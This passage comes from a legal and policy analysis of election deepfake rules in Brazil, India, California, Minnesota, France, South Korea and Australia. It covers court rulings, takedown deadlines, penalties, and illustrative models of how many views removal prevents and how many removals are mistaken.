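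Few voters probably thought the president had really played a match against the Bolsonaro family. Mendonça cited the realism of the images and the habits of social media users, but no viewer misled by the video. His order makes more sense as enforcement of the labelling requirement, which applies to synthetic campaign material whether or not it deceives anyone.

The remedy was also limited. Farias and the company running Instagram each had 24 hours to delete the post, and the company had to report back to the court. Farias could not publish the post again, or anything substantially equivalent, without a clear AI label. Both faced fines for disobeying. Mendonça refused the hash-blocking and the warning to other platforms, because broad automatic blocking could also remove journalism and comment about the dispute. The Liberal Party could ask again if it found specific copies, coordinated sharing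 or attempts to evade the order.

The order allowed Farias to repost the match with a label, so it treated the video as a labelling offence rather than a breach of the 2024 ban on deepfakes, which applies even to labelled videos. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques voted for the same result but argued in a separate opinion that the video also broke the ban. He considered it unlawful to fabricate a person's speech, even if it misleads nobody and flatters the person shown, because voters should decide based on real events.

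### What counts as a deepfake

Azevedo Marques's position lost on 1 September, when the court voted four to three to refuse an urgent order against an AI-made video, according to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026). The video showed former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio. The Liberal Party had shown it at the convention that made Flávio its candidate, and the alliance of parties around Lula's Workers' Party had asked for the order.

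The ruling narrowed the ban in two ways. AI-made content now counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording and is meant to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or words of a living, dead or fictional person. By five votes to two, the justices also held that the ban covers only campaign advertising. They held, again by four to three, that streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into illegal early campaigning.

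Even a lifelike replica of a politician can therefore escape the ban because of where a party shows it. The convention video clearly had electoral value for Flávio Bolsonaro, and anyone could watch it online. However, the realism test protects caricatures and obvious jokes that Azevedo Marques's approach would have made unlawful. The ruling could affect more than 50 other lawsuits, including cases about simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

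The ban still covers invented people. In July, the regional court in the state of Alagoas ordered the removal of a post in which an AI-made "granny of the backlands" urged people to vote for the politician known as JHC, according to Gullino (2026), in *Justiça Eleitoral barra personagem criada por IA*. After September, a judge would have to decide whether the character looks real and whether the post is campaign advertising.

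### Removal without an order

Until June 2025, Brazilian internet law generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform had disobeyed a court order to remove it. The Supreme Federal Court, which is separate from the TSE, then ruled that this rule did too little to protect people's rights and democracy. As Boselli and colleagues explain, a platform is now usually liable if it leaves a post up after the person affected notifies it, although liability for alleged defamation still requires a court order. The court left election law and the TSE's resolutions as a separate regime.

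Under that regime, platforms must immediately remove synthetic media that breaks the labelling requirement or the blackout, either on their own initiative or by court order. A platform that fails to do so during the election period is jointly liable with the person who posted the media. Since March 2026, a platform that knows an electoral court has ordered a post removed must also remove identical or substantially equivalent posts without a new order, or face the same liability. A judge can notify other platforms so that they act as well, which Mendonça declined to do in the football case.

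The TSE also requires platforms to draw up compliance plans with measurable targets and to give candidates and parties a dedicated channel for reporting violations. The rules as written do not give ordinary users a right to use that channel.

The main weakness is that the rules do not specify when the duty begins. Boselli and colleagues ask whether removal must immediately follow the post's publication, the platform's discovery that it is unlawful, a private complaint or a court order. If the duty begins at publication, a platform has to examine every post for unlabelled synthetic media, but if it begins with a court order, requiring the platform to act on its "own initiative" adds very little. The rule on copies adds to the uncertainty because it expressly requires no new order, which could imply that other removals do need one.

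If someone paid to promote an unlawful post, an older article of the same resolution makes the platform liable only after it disobeys a specific court order. The 2026 amendments created four exceptions: false claims about the voting system, incitement of crimes against the democratic state, posts encouraging the overthrow of the constitutional order, and political violence against women. Synthetic media is not among them. On one reading, a platform must remove an unlabelled deepfake immediately if a user posted it for free, but can wait for a court order if someone paid the platform to spread it. Boselli and colleagues urged the TSE to clarify which rule prevails.

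Users also have uneven protection against mistaken removals. In the four exceptional cases, the platform must explain the removal to the user and allow an appeal, and the user can ask a court to restore the post. The resolution does not expressly extend those rights to ordinary posts that platforms remove as unlawful synthetic media, where mistakes are likely because the platform has to judge realism, labelling and electoral purpose. The campaign advertising rules do not cover private messages that individuals send consensually to one another or within restricted groups, so these duties do not apply to a deepfake that spreads through family WhatsApp groups.

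### The blackout before the vote

A lawsuit that takes a week is of little use against a video that appears two days before polling. The case for the blackout, as made in an interview published by Correio Braziliense (2026), is that a forged video can reach millions of people in minutes, while removal orders and official denials take longer and often come too late to undo the damage. Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted Resolution 23.755 and later became the TSE's president, told his colleagues that the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises in the most critical part of the election.

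Boselli and colleagues suggest that the TSE had the 2025 Buenos Aires city legislative election in mind. Hours before the vote, an AI-generated video falsely showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn and asking people to vote for her rival Manuel Adorni.

Paying to promote campaign material online in the last 48 hours before the vote had been banned since 2024. The blackout on new synthetic content of candidates and public figures, labelled or not, starts a day earlier and also covers unpaid posts.

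At first it was unclear whether the blackout added anything, because, as Boselli and colleagues pointed out, the 2024 ban already prohibited deepfakes at any time. They guessed that the court had meant to ban all synthetic content in the final days, including lawful and labelled material, but had worded the rule badly.

Once the September ruling limited the standing ban to realistic content, the blackout became the stricter rule, because its text contains no realism test. A labelled AI cartoon of a candidate could be lawful on the Wednesday before a Sunday vote and unlawful on the Friday. The justices have also defended the preventive approach in general. *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026) reports that Azevedo Marques argued in June that generative AI made the electoral courts' work harder and called for preventive measures against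 deepfakes.

The wording could still cause disputes. Nunes Marques told the court that the rule covers content that modifies a person's image or voice, but the text covers content that uses them, which could include a genuine photograph of a candidate on an AI-made background. It is also unclear whether "new" content includes reposts. A synthetic video from the previous week can presumably stay online, but a supporter who reposts it on the eve of the vote might be breaking the blackout.

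The blackout is the easiest of Brazil's rules for a platform or judge to apply quickly, though. They need to establish the date, the person shown and whether AI was used, and only the last is likely to be difficult. They don't have to decide whether the scene is true, whether the clip is convincing or whether its label is big enough.

### The October 2026 elections

Lawsuits over deepfakes in Brazil multiplied between the last two elections. *Construindo Consensos* (Junquilho, Silveira and colleagues, 2024) collected the regional courts' rulings on deepfakes in the 2024 municipal elections, the first since the ban. Two years later, a research centre at the same institute, IDP, and the legal database Jusbrasil identified 403 deepfake rulings since 2020, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026). The newspaper reported a 356%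 rise in 2026. If that figure compares 2026 with 2025, steep growth would be almost automatic, because Brazil held no regular elections in 2025. A comparison with 2024 would be much more informative.

By 22 October, the TSE had counted a record 804 lawsuits in the final stretch of the runoff, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde e contabiliza mais de 800 ações na reta final* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of campaign disputes. Deepfakes and the campaigns' use of WhatsApp channels were among the court's main difficulties.

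The TSE acted against the leading candidates. On 22 September, TARDE's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026) reported that the court had ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake linking Lula's son to social security fraud, and had threatened him with a fine. The court could issue the order even though the son was not a candidate, because the Brazilian ban protects the election as well as the people standing in it.

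The largest reported order came on 21 October, four days before the runoff. At the request of Lula's campaign, Nunes Marques suspended 20 posts, including posts by Flávio Bolsonaro and three federal deputies who supported him, and barred them from sharing the messages again. The campaign alleged that members of Congress were spreading deepfakes in an organised way. It cited 32 profiles with a combined 1.4 million followers, according to Estado de Minas' *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). The runoff's blackout did not apply to the posts because it began a day after the order. Nunes Marques relied on his finding that they contained false messages made with AI.

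In these cases, judges were willing to act within days of a vote, but a 24-hour deadline starts only with the order. The football video already had 30,600 views before the Liberal Party's petition reached the court, and the full court gave its approval two months after Farias posted the video.

A binding order does not guarantee punctual compliance either. Lula's coalition had accused Meta of restricting the reach of the coalition's posts and of failing in its duties on fake profiles, synthetic media and AI tools. The TSE ordered Meta to carry out 17 instructions by the end of the runoff, with a daily fine for delay. In his vote after the election, Bellizze concluded that Meta had complied only in part and late, and he proposed a coercive fine. He also argued that the end of the election did not make the case pointless, because otherwise a platform could escape the consequences by waiting.

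One of those instructions was in tension with the duty to remove. The court had prohibited Meta from restricting the delivery of posts about the two candidates, to keep the contest equal. Meta therefore risked liability if it left a deepfake online, but it also risked breaking the rule on equal treatment if it limited political posts too broadly. By contrast, a rule that punishes only failure to remove encourages platforms to delete doubtful posts.

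### Shorter deadlines in India, and California's failed one

India gives platforms far less time. Amendments to its IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cut the time for removing unlawful content after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. When a person complains of an intimate image or an impersonation, including an artificially altered picture, the limit has fallen from 24 hours to two. A candidate whose likeness appears in a deepfake could use the two-hour route without going through an official.

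India penalizes platforms indirectly for missing a takedown deadline. They can lose their protection under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which exempts platforms from liability for what their users post as long as they follow the rules. The country's election commission set its own limit in May 2024, when it told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning of them. It applied the same limit to platforms in the state elections of spring 2026.

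India's three-hour deadline is short enough for a takedown to matter on the eve of a vote, but it leaves a platform little time to do anything except comply, particularly if the notice arrives at night or concerns a regional language for which the platform has few moderators. In Brazil, a judge considers whether a post is satire before the 24-hour deadline starts, whereas in India whoever sends the notice makes that assessment, and the platform has a strong reason not to question it.

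California tried to place a similar duty on platforms without involving an official. Its 2024 law AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in the state to remove materially deceptive, digitally altered content about candidates and elections within 72 hours of a user's report. The duty began 120 days before an election. Candidates and officials dissatisfied with a platform's response could ask a court to order removal.

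| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT Rules | Court order or government notice | 3 hours | Possible loss of immunity for the post |
| India, IT Rules | Complaint of impersonation or an intimate image | 2 hours | Possible loss of immunity for the post |
| Brazil, urgent order in the football case | The court's order | 24 hours | Fine |
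| Brazil, platforms' own duty | Not specified | "Immediate" | Joint liability with the poster |
| California, AB 2655 (struck down) | A user's report | 72 hours | Court order to remove |

The social network X, the satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged the law in court. In August 2025, the federal judge John Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws.

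AB 2655 directly conflicted with Section 230 because it let candidates sue platforms over decisions to keep or delete a user's post, which are a publisher's decisions. The law provided for removal orders instead of damages, but that did not avoid the conflict, because Section 230 bars lawsuits under inconsistent state laws as well as liability. Mendez did not have to decide whether the law also violated free speech, the ground on which AB 2839, California's companion law against people who post deepfakes, failed.

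Section 230 stops states from imposing a duty on platforms to remove such content, but it does not stop Congress. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover a fake video of a candidate announcing that she will close a hospital. To have that video removed, an American candidate has to either persuade the platform to apply its own policies or sue the person who posted it.

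## Speed, wrong decisions and the right to be heard

Most posts get most of their views within hours, so deleting one later prevents few of them. The effect on an election is also hard to repair afterwards. On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election amid suspicions of foreign interference and mass manipulation online, according to the French government's *Étude d’impact* (2026), an impact study for a bill on that subject. A rerun requires a second campaign and discards every vote already cast, so it is hardly a remedy for a single fake video. Authorities therefore want to act within hours, when they know least about a post and its publisher has had no chance to answer.

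### How soon people see a post

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured how quickly tweets collected views, soon after Twitter, now X, began publishing view counts for each tweet. On average, views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting. The median tweet took about 80 minutes to collect half of its total views. After 24 hours, about 95% of tweets drew no meaningful number of further views.

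Suppose that the number of views a post has yet to receive halves every 80 minutes. A takedown after three hours, or 2.25 half-lives, could prevent 21% of the post's views. A takedown after 24 hours, or 18 half-lives, could prevent about four views in a million.

Videos can draw attention for much longer. *Whose Advantage?* (2022), which compares attention to controversial topics on YouTube and Twitter, measures a video's half-life in days over a 120-day window. The last column of the table below assumes a half-life of three days, purely for illustration.

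| Time from posting to removal | Rule or record with that delay | Views prevented, 80-minute half-life | Views prevented, 3-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | India, complaint of impersonation | 35% | 98% |
| 3 hours | India, official notice | 21% | 97% |
| 24 hours | Brazil, order in the football case | Almost none | 79% |
| 72 hours | California's AB 2655 (struck down) | None | 50% |
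| 3.5 days | South Korea, average for Korean sites | None | 45% |
| 13.6 days | South Korea, average for foreign sites | None | 4% |

The legal deadlines look better here than in practice because they run from a notice, complaint or order, not from publication. If an official finds a post five hours after it went up and the platform then uses all of its three hours, only 1.6% of the views are still to come, assuming an 80-minute half-life.

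However, 80 minutes is the median for all tweets in early 2023, and most tweets reach few people. The 5% that still drew views after a day may include many of the posts that could affect an election, and removing those posts on the second day could still prevent many views.

### Copies and reposts

Copies of a post can matter more than the original. On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, the parody maker who helped defeat California's laws, posted an AI-made video of Kamala Harris with a "PARODY" label. Elon Musk shared it on X without saying that it was a parody. Users retweeted the video more than 240,000 times, according to the appeals court opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

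Suppose a fake would get 100,000 views if nobody removed it. Other users upload it again after 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, and each copy would get 50,000 views, for a total of 300,000. Assuming a half-life of 80 minutes, the results of four kinds of takedown are as follows.

| Takedown | Views prevented | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the original after 3 hours and ignore the copies | 21,000 | 7% |
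| Delete every upload 3 hours after it appears | 63,000 | 21% |
| Delete everything 24 hours after the original and block new copies from then on | 52,000 | 17% |
| Delete the original after 3 hours and block all copies | 221,000 | 74% |

A takedown that comes a day late but covers copies prevents more than twice as many views as a fast one that covers only the original. This supports Brazil's rule that platforms must remove substantially equivalent posts without a new order. Even a late order has some value if people are still uploading the clip, almost entirely because it stops further uploads.

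Blocking copies also increases the harm of a wrong decision. If the original was lawful, the fastest method suppresses 221,000 views of lawful speech. Automatic matching may block journalism too, as Justice Mendonça feared in the football case.

### How many removals are mistakes

Suppose users and software flag 10,000 posts during a restricted period, and 2,000 of them are unlawful. Reviewers remove 90% of the unlawful posts and 10% of the lawful ones, so they take down 1,800 posts correctly and 800 by mistake. They judge 90% of the flagged posts correctly, but 31% of their removals are wrong because lawful posts outnumber unlawful ones four to one.

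The result moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Unlawful share of flagged posts | Unlawful posts removed | Lawful posts removed | Right removals | Wrong removals | Mistaken share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 1,800 | 800 | 31% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 450 | 950 | 68% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% | 1,800 | 160 | 8% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 1,200 | 3,200 | 73% |

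The share of flagged posts that are unlawful depends on the law and on who does the flagging. South Korea's ban covers nearly all realistic AI-made campaigning, so much of what its commission flags is probably unlawful. Under a narrower ban, or after a wave of complaints from rival campaigns, reviewers would see more lawful posts and make more mistakes, even if they were equally skilled.

The South Korean interior ministry's figure for its detection model, about 92% accuracy in validation, can replace the example's invented numbers for software, but it doesn't determine how many removals would be wrong. If half of the validation files were fakes, a model could reach 92% by catching every fake and wrongly flagging 16% of genuine files, or by catching 84% of fakes and never flagging a genuine file. If officials removed everything the software flagged in the example, and every AI-made post in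 it were unlawful, the first model would cause 1,280 wrong removals, or 39% of the total, and the second would cause none. Accuracy also tends to fall outside the laboratory, on compressed clips and on the output of generators newer than the test files.

A human check should reduce these errors. Suppose that software screens 2,000 unlawful posts and 8,000 lawful ones, catching 92% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flagging 8% of the lawful ones, and that an official who is right nine times in ten must confirm each flag. If the official's errors were unrelated to the software's, 1,656 posts would be removed correctly and 64 wrongly, so fewer than 4% of removals would be mistakes. But their errors are probably related when the question is whether AI made a clip, because the Korean commission's staff use software when they cannot tell by eye. The official helps more in judging whether the post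 is campaigning, which the software does not assess.

The French government's study has figures on how judges ruled on requests to block, remove or de-index online content of every kind. From 2020 to 2024, French courts of first instance ruled on 909 such requests and refused 235, about a quarter. Courts of appeal ruled on 37 cases and fully upheld only 15, reversing 12 entirely and 10 in part. A reversal can favour either side, and because losing parties choose which cases to appeal, the error rate across all 909 must be much lower than these reversals suggest. Still, the judges had weeks or months and heard legal argument, so an election official with an hour to assess a thirty-second clip is unlikely to do better.

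Removing posts sooner does not by itself change the ratio of right to wrong removals. If lawful and unlawful posts attract equal audiences, faster removal prevents more views of both. With 1,800 right removals and 800 wrong ones, removal does more good than harm only if losing a lawful view is less than 2.25 times as harmful as allowing an unlawful one. Faster decisions help only while that condition holds, and pressure to decide quickly can make reviewers less accurate.

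A 31% error rate would mean about 3,200 mistakes among the 10,510 requests that South Korea's commission sent in 2025. The true number is probably lower because the Korean ban is broad.

### What fair procedure can mean within hours

The people behind the 800 wrongly removed posts could have up to six kinds of protection.

| Protection | What the poster gets | Earliest realistic time | Value after the vote |
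|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word that the post is down and who asked for this | The moment of removal | Necessary for any later claim |
| Reasons | The rule and the facts that broke it | Within hours | Necessary for an appeal |
| Hearing | A chance to answer the accusation | Hours in writing, days in person | Little for the poster |
| Appeal | A new decision by someone else | Several days | Guidance for the next election |
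| Restoration | The post back online | Minutes after a new decision | Almost none for a campaign post |
| Compensation | Money for a wrongful removal | Months | Undiminished |

Notice can go out automatically, because the platform already has a way to reach the account holder. Giving reasons takes a little longer, but an official has to identify the relevant facts anyway to reach a decision. A poster told only that a post "violates election law" has nothing to dispute, but one told that the candidate's voice is synthetic and the caption asks for votes can send in the original recording. Specific reasons can therefore also help correct mistakes.

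Enforcers could staff hearings at this volume. Half an hour for each of the 2,600 removals in the example comes to 1,300 hours, or one 40-hour week for about 33 people. South Korea's commission had 440 people on its 2026 team. The main obstacle is delay. If an official sends notice at midnight and waits until morning for the poster's reply, a post with an 80-minute half-life will have reached nearly all of its eventual audience.

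A hearing before removal works only for posts that spread slowly. If a post spreads quickly, officials can remove it first and hear the poster within a day. They could also ask the platform to stop recommending the post for a few hours while the poster responds. This pause limits the harm if either side turns out to be wrong.

Restoring a post, like taking one down, has less effect the later it happens. If a lawful post comes down after three hours and returns after a day, most of its audience has moved on, and the missing 21% of its views may never come. If a platform blocks the post at upload, the publisher loses the whole audience. The publisher can post it again, but doing so on the eve of the vote is no use.

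Compensation can still be paid after an election, but lost income is hard to prove. Kohls earns his living from his videos, yet he failed to show a US court that Minnesota's ban had cost him any income. Most people who post political jokes earn nothing from them. A fixed payment for each wrong removal would avoid the need to prove a loss and make the authority bear part of the cost of its errors. At €200 each, the 800 wrong removals in the example would cost €160,000.

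### France's 48-hour judge

A French law of December 2018 allows prosecutors, candidates, parties and anyone else with a legal interest to ask a Paris court to stop the spread of false claims. It covers false information in general rather than synthetic media specifically. The court must hear the case and rule within 48 hours. Moutchou's *Amendement n° 25 (Rect)* (2018), which the National Assembly adopted while considering the bill, gave the losing side 24 hours to appeal and the appeal court 48 hours to decide. Together those limits come to five days. But a judge who misses the 48-hour deadline faces no consequence, according to Seban & Associés' *Fake News* (2019), a note by a French law firm.

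The procedure applies only from three months before the month of an election until the result. The claim must concern a fact, be inaccurate or misleading, and be likely to distort the vote. Someone must also be spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means, such as paid promotion or bots. In December 2018, France's Constitutional Council added that the claim's falsity and the risk to the vote must both be obvious. It excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations.

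The procedure has produced only one ruling since 2018. The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris (2019) gave it on 17 May 2019, nine days before the European elections. On 1 May the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, had tweeted that people had attacked a Paris hospital, the Pitié-Salpêtrière, assaulted its staff and injured a policeman. Press reports soon contradicted him, and by 3 May, according to the claimants, he had conceded that "attack" was the wrong word. On 10 May two elected politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, summoned Twitter France to court to have the tweet removed.

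The court heard the case on 16 May and rejected the request the next day. It found that the minister had exaggerated, but that demonstrators had entered the hospital grounds. It had no evidence of bots or paid promotion. It also saw no obvious risk to the election, since the press had challenged the tweet at once and voters could form their own view.

The court ruled quickly once it had heard the parties, but its ruling came 16 days after the tweet because the claimants took nine days to sue and another week passed before judgment. The court may still have met its deadline, which runs from when a case reaches it, but the judgment does not include that date. On the 80-minute assumption, whether the court met the deadline made no difference, because the tweet's audience had moved on long before anyone sued.

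A fast case can also be decided without hearing the person who wrote the post. The claimants had sued Twitter France, which only sold advertising, and the court dismissed that claim as inadmissible. It had a host before it only because the Irish company that hosted the tweets joined the case voluntarily. The claimants had not summoned Castaner, who wrote the tweet, but he also joined voluntarily. A minister soon learns of a lawsuit about his own words, but an ordinary user might find out only when the post disappeared. French officials count the hearing of both sides among the procedure's safeguards, but it guarantees a hearing to the defendant, who may be only the platform.

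The French procedure would not help the mayoral candidate in the hospital clip. The law requires automated or paid distribution, and the man just posted the clip himself. It also does not cover municipal elections. In July 2026 the government proposed extending the law to all elections and creating a similar procedure, for use outside election periods, against false claims that threaten fundamental national interests.

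Ministers want the special procedure because the ordinary ones are slow. Their study puts the average length of other removal cases at about seven months, which matches its data for appeals. First-instance courts took 2.4 months on average in 2024, up from 0.3 in 2021. The study measures the wider procedure's success by the increase in removals that judges order, so wrong orders count as much as right ones.

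The Paris judgment can count in the procedure's favour. The court refused to order the deletion of a lawful political statement, and it gave detailed reasons before the vote. But the conditions that protected Castaner's tweet also exclude most political deepfakes that ordinary users post. Judges can decide within 48 hours when the law limits them to obvious cases, but obvious cases that also involve bots or paid promotion seem to reach the court very rarely.

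### Reviewing the ban itself

Courts have been even slower to decide whether the bans are lawful. In September 2024, Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican member of Minnesota's legislature, sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, over the state's ban. They brought a pre-enforcement challenge, meaning that they sued before the law had been applied to them. They argued that the law violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the ban while the case continued.

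Judge Laura Provinzino heard the request on 17 December 2024, six weeks after the presidential election that had prompted it, and refused it on 10 January 2025. The same day, she excluded a statement by the state's expert Jeff Hancock, who had concluded that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. Hancock had used ChatGPT, which generated some nonexistent references, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the case page of the plaintiffs' lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

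The Eighth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, upheld the refusal on 9 February 2026 without deciding the free-speech question. It held that Kohls lacked standing, the right to sue over a real injury suffered or threatened, because he labels his videos as parody. A reasonable person would therefore not take them for real, and the Minnesota ban does not cover them. Kohls also argued that the law would deter other people from sharing his work. The court replied that he had offered no evidence of this and that users had shared his Harris video in huge numbers.

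Franson did have standing, because she had re-shared Musk's unlabelled version, which the law arguably forbade. She lost because she had waited 16 months to challenge the ban, which she had voted for and which became law in May 2023. She argued that the legislature had amended the law in July 2024, but the judges found that the amendments had changed only its timing and penalties. She also argued that 2023 had no federal elections, but the judges answered that it had state and local ones.

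These rules make it hard to get an early ruling. To have standing, a challenger must have done, or plausibly intend to do, something the law may forbid. To get an injunction, the challenger must also sue promptly, perhaps before any election has made the law matter to them. But the judges fairly answered complaints about lost time by saying that preliminary injunctions are for emergencies and that the plaintiffs had agreed to halt the main case during their appeal. The court thought the case could otherwise have come close to a final ruling in that year.

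In California, by contrast, Kohls won a preliminary injunction on 2 October 2024, about a month before the same election. He had challenged a new law immediately, after Governor Gavin Newsom singled out his video as an example of what it would forbid.

In 2025, X argued that Minnesota's ban violated free speech and conflicted with Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms. The court paused the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended and let X proceed on Section 230 alone, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

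On 2 December 2025 Provinzino rejected that claim for lack of standing. X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent that Minnesota's ban requires, and its lawyer conceded this in court, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The judge noted that X said it leaves users to correct misleading posts and is indifferent to why they shared them. X had won on Section 230 in California four months earlier, but California's law required platforms themselves to remove posts, so X did not need to show that it meant to deceive anyone.

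Another Minnesota case suggests how much the timing of a ruling can vary. On 29 July 2026, xAI, Musk's AI company, asked a judge to block a state law against AI-made nude images three days before it took effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused an immediate order, citing the Kohls decision and the nearly three months that xAI had waited since the governor signed the law. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that an appeals court temporarily blocked the law on 2 October. Delay in suing therefore does not always prevent a challenger from getting a law blocked.

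In the other, a group wanted to say publicly that certain people with felony convictions could not vote. The trial judge refused to suspend the law that blocked the group from doing so. The Eighth Circuit disagreed with that refusal in an opinion by Judge Stras (2026), issued on 20 August 2026, ten months after it took up the appeal. Even a successful appeal can last longer than a campaign.

The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the Kohls case. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the trial court is holding it for possible coordination with X's suit. X has since amended its complaint, and by September 2026 Ellison had asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. If Ellison succeeds, a ruling on the constitutional question will depend on Franson's remaining claim,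 new evidence from Kohls, or a prosecution in which the defendant raises it.

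## Fines, criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits

A prosecution takes months, so it can only deter future fakes. Its deterrent effect depends on the size of the penalty, the chance of receiving it and what the person making the fake hopes to gain. In South Korea, campaigning with deepfakes is punishable by up to seven years in prison. In late 2026, a court imposed a fine of 2 million won (about US$1,360) on the first would-be candidate whom the election commission had reported over a deepfake.

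### Penalties on paper

The South Korean range comes from 한국법률일보, and Minnesota's comes from FindLaw, a legal information site. The Australian and Canadian figures come from Roth and Gotsis. The Texas offence is a Class A misdemeanor, and the state's Penal Code sets the penalty limits for that class. Brazilian judges base their fines on Article 57-D of the Elections Law.

| Place | Penalty | Details |
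|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to 7 years in prison, or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won | For campaigning with a deepfake in the 90-day period |
| Minnesota | Up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to US$1,000, or both | First offence |
| Minnesota | Up to 1 year, US$3,000, or both | Intent to cause violence or bodily harm |
| Minnesota | Up to 5 years, US$10,000, or both | Repeat offence within five years |
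| Texas | Up to 1 year in jail, US$4,000, or both | |
| New South Wales | Up to 6 months in prison, A$6,600, or both | A$33,000 for an organisation |
| South Australia | Up to A$5,000 | A$10,000 for an organisation |
| Manitoba | Up to C$20,000 a day | For ignoring a notice to stop |
| Brazil | R$5,000 to R$30,000 | An electoral judge imposes it, without a criminal trial |

South Korea's minimum fine is about US$6,800 at the exchange rate MLex used in December 2025. That is more than the maximum in Texas and almost seven times the maximum for a first offence in Minnesota.

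Unlike the other fines, Manitoba's daily fine accumulates only if someone continues the offence after the province's Commissioner of Elections sends them a stop notice. Someone who defies a notice and leaves a deepfake online for the last ten days of a campaign could owe C$200,000. The man who posted the hospital clip would owe nothing under this provision if he deleted it as soon as the notice arrived, even if most of the town had already watched it.

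Of the two Australian states, New South Wales covers more material. It bans deepfakes in anything intended or able to influence a vote, including ordinary social media posts. South Australia's offence, created in 2024, covers only electoral advertisements, meaning advertisements with content calculated to affect the result. A prosecutor there would first have to persuade a court that a thirty-second clip on a private account is an advertisement.

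On 21 March 2026, South Australia held its first general election since the offence took effect. Roth and Gotsis published their paper the following month and mentioned no prosecution in their account of the offence. That is weak evidence that there were none, because a case could still have been under investigation. New South Wales will first apply its own offences at a general election in 2027.

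Australia's lapsed federal bill would have set a civil penalty of up to A$330,000, 66 times the South Australian maximum for an individual. It would have applied mainly to paid advertising and excluded communication whose dominant purpose was satirical, academic, educational or artistic.

### From complaint to verdict in South Korea

On 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election, South Korea's election commission filed its first criminal complaint under the deepfake ban, against three people who ran YouTube channels. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, they allegedly posted images of candidates sitting in cells in prison uniform 35 times on online community boards. They also allegedly posted ten videos on YouTube channels with large audiences, in which AI-made female newsreaders promoted or attacked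 candidates. The complaint mainly concerned Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party and Kim Moon-soo of the People Power Party.

The ban applies to the newsreader videos because it also covers invented people. The prison images show real candidates, but many people would have taken them as an accusation or a wish rather than as photographs. The commission still treated them as hard to distinguish from reality.

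It is less clear what happened to the three people in the commission's complaint. Police investigated 26 people for deepfake campaigning at that election and sent three to prosecutors, according to 최. The number matches, but the police figures do not name anyone or cover what happened after the referral. Prosecutors had until 3 December 2025 to bring charges, because the time limit for prosecuting election offences in South Korea is generally six months after the vote.

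In December 2025, a local election commission in North Gyeongsang province fined two people 5 million won each. These were probably administrative penalties, perhaps for leaving out a label, because the amount was half the minimum criminal fine and an election commission cannot convict anybody.

The first case against a candidate began on 9 February 2026, when the commission complained about Park Seong-jin, the would-be district mayor in Ulsan whose video invented an honour from *TIME* magazine. OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* also records this as the first time a candidate was reported to police over a deepfake. On 3 December, 세계일보's *“타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결* (2026) reported that the Ulsan District Court had fined a would-be candidate in their fifties 2 million won for a video that made it look as if they had been on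 the magazine's cover. The newspaper does not name the defendant, but the city, the magazine and the history of the complaint all match Park's case.

The video appeared before the 90-day restricted period opened on 5 March, so neither the ban on campaigning with deepfakes nor its minimum fine of 10 million won applied. The case instead fell under a newer rule that raises the penalty for using a deepfake to publish false statements. This helps explain why Korean sources disagree about which case came first. The YouTubers were the first people the commission reported under the campaigning ban, and the Ulsan candidate was the first it reported under the rule on false statements.

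The Ulsan case took almost ten months from complaint to reported verdict, although the facts were simple. Anyone could check whether the magazine had run the cover, and the maker of the video was the person who benefited from it.

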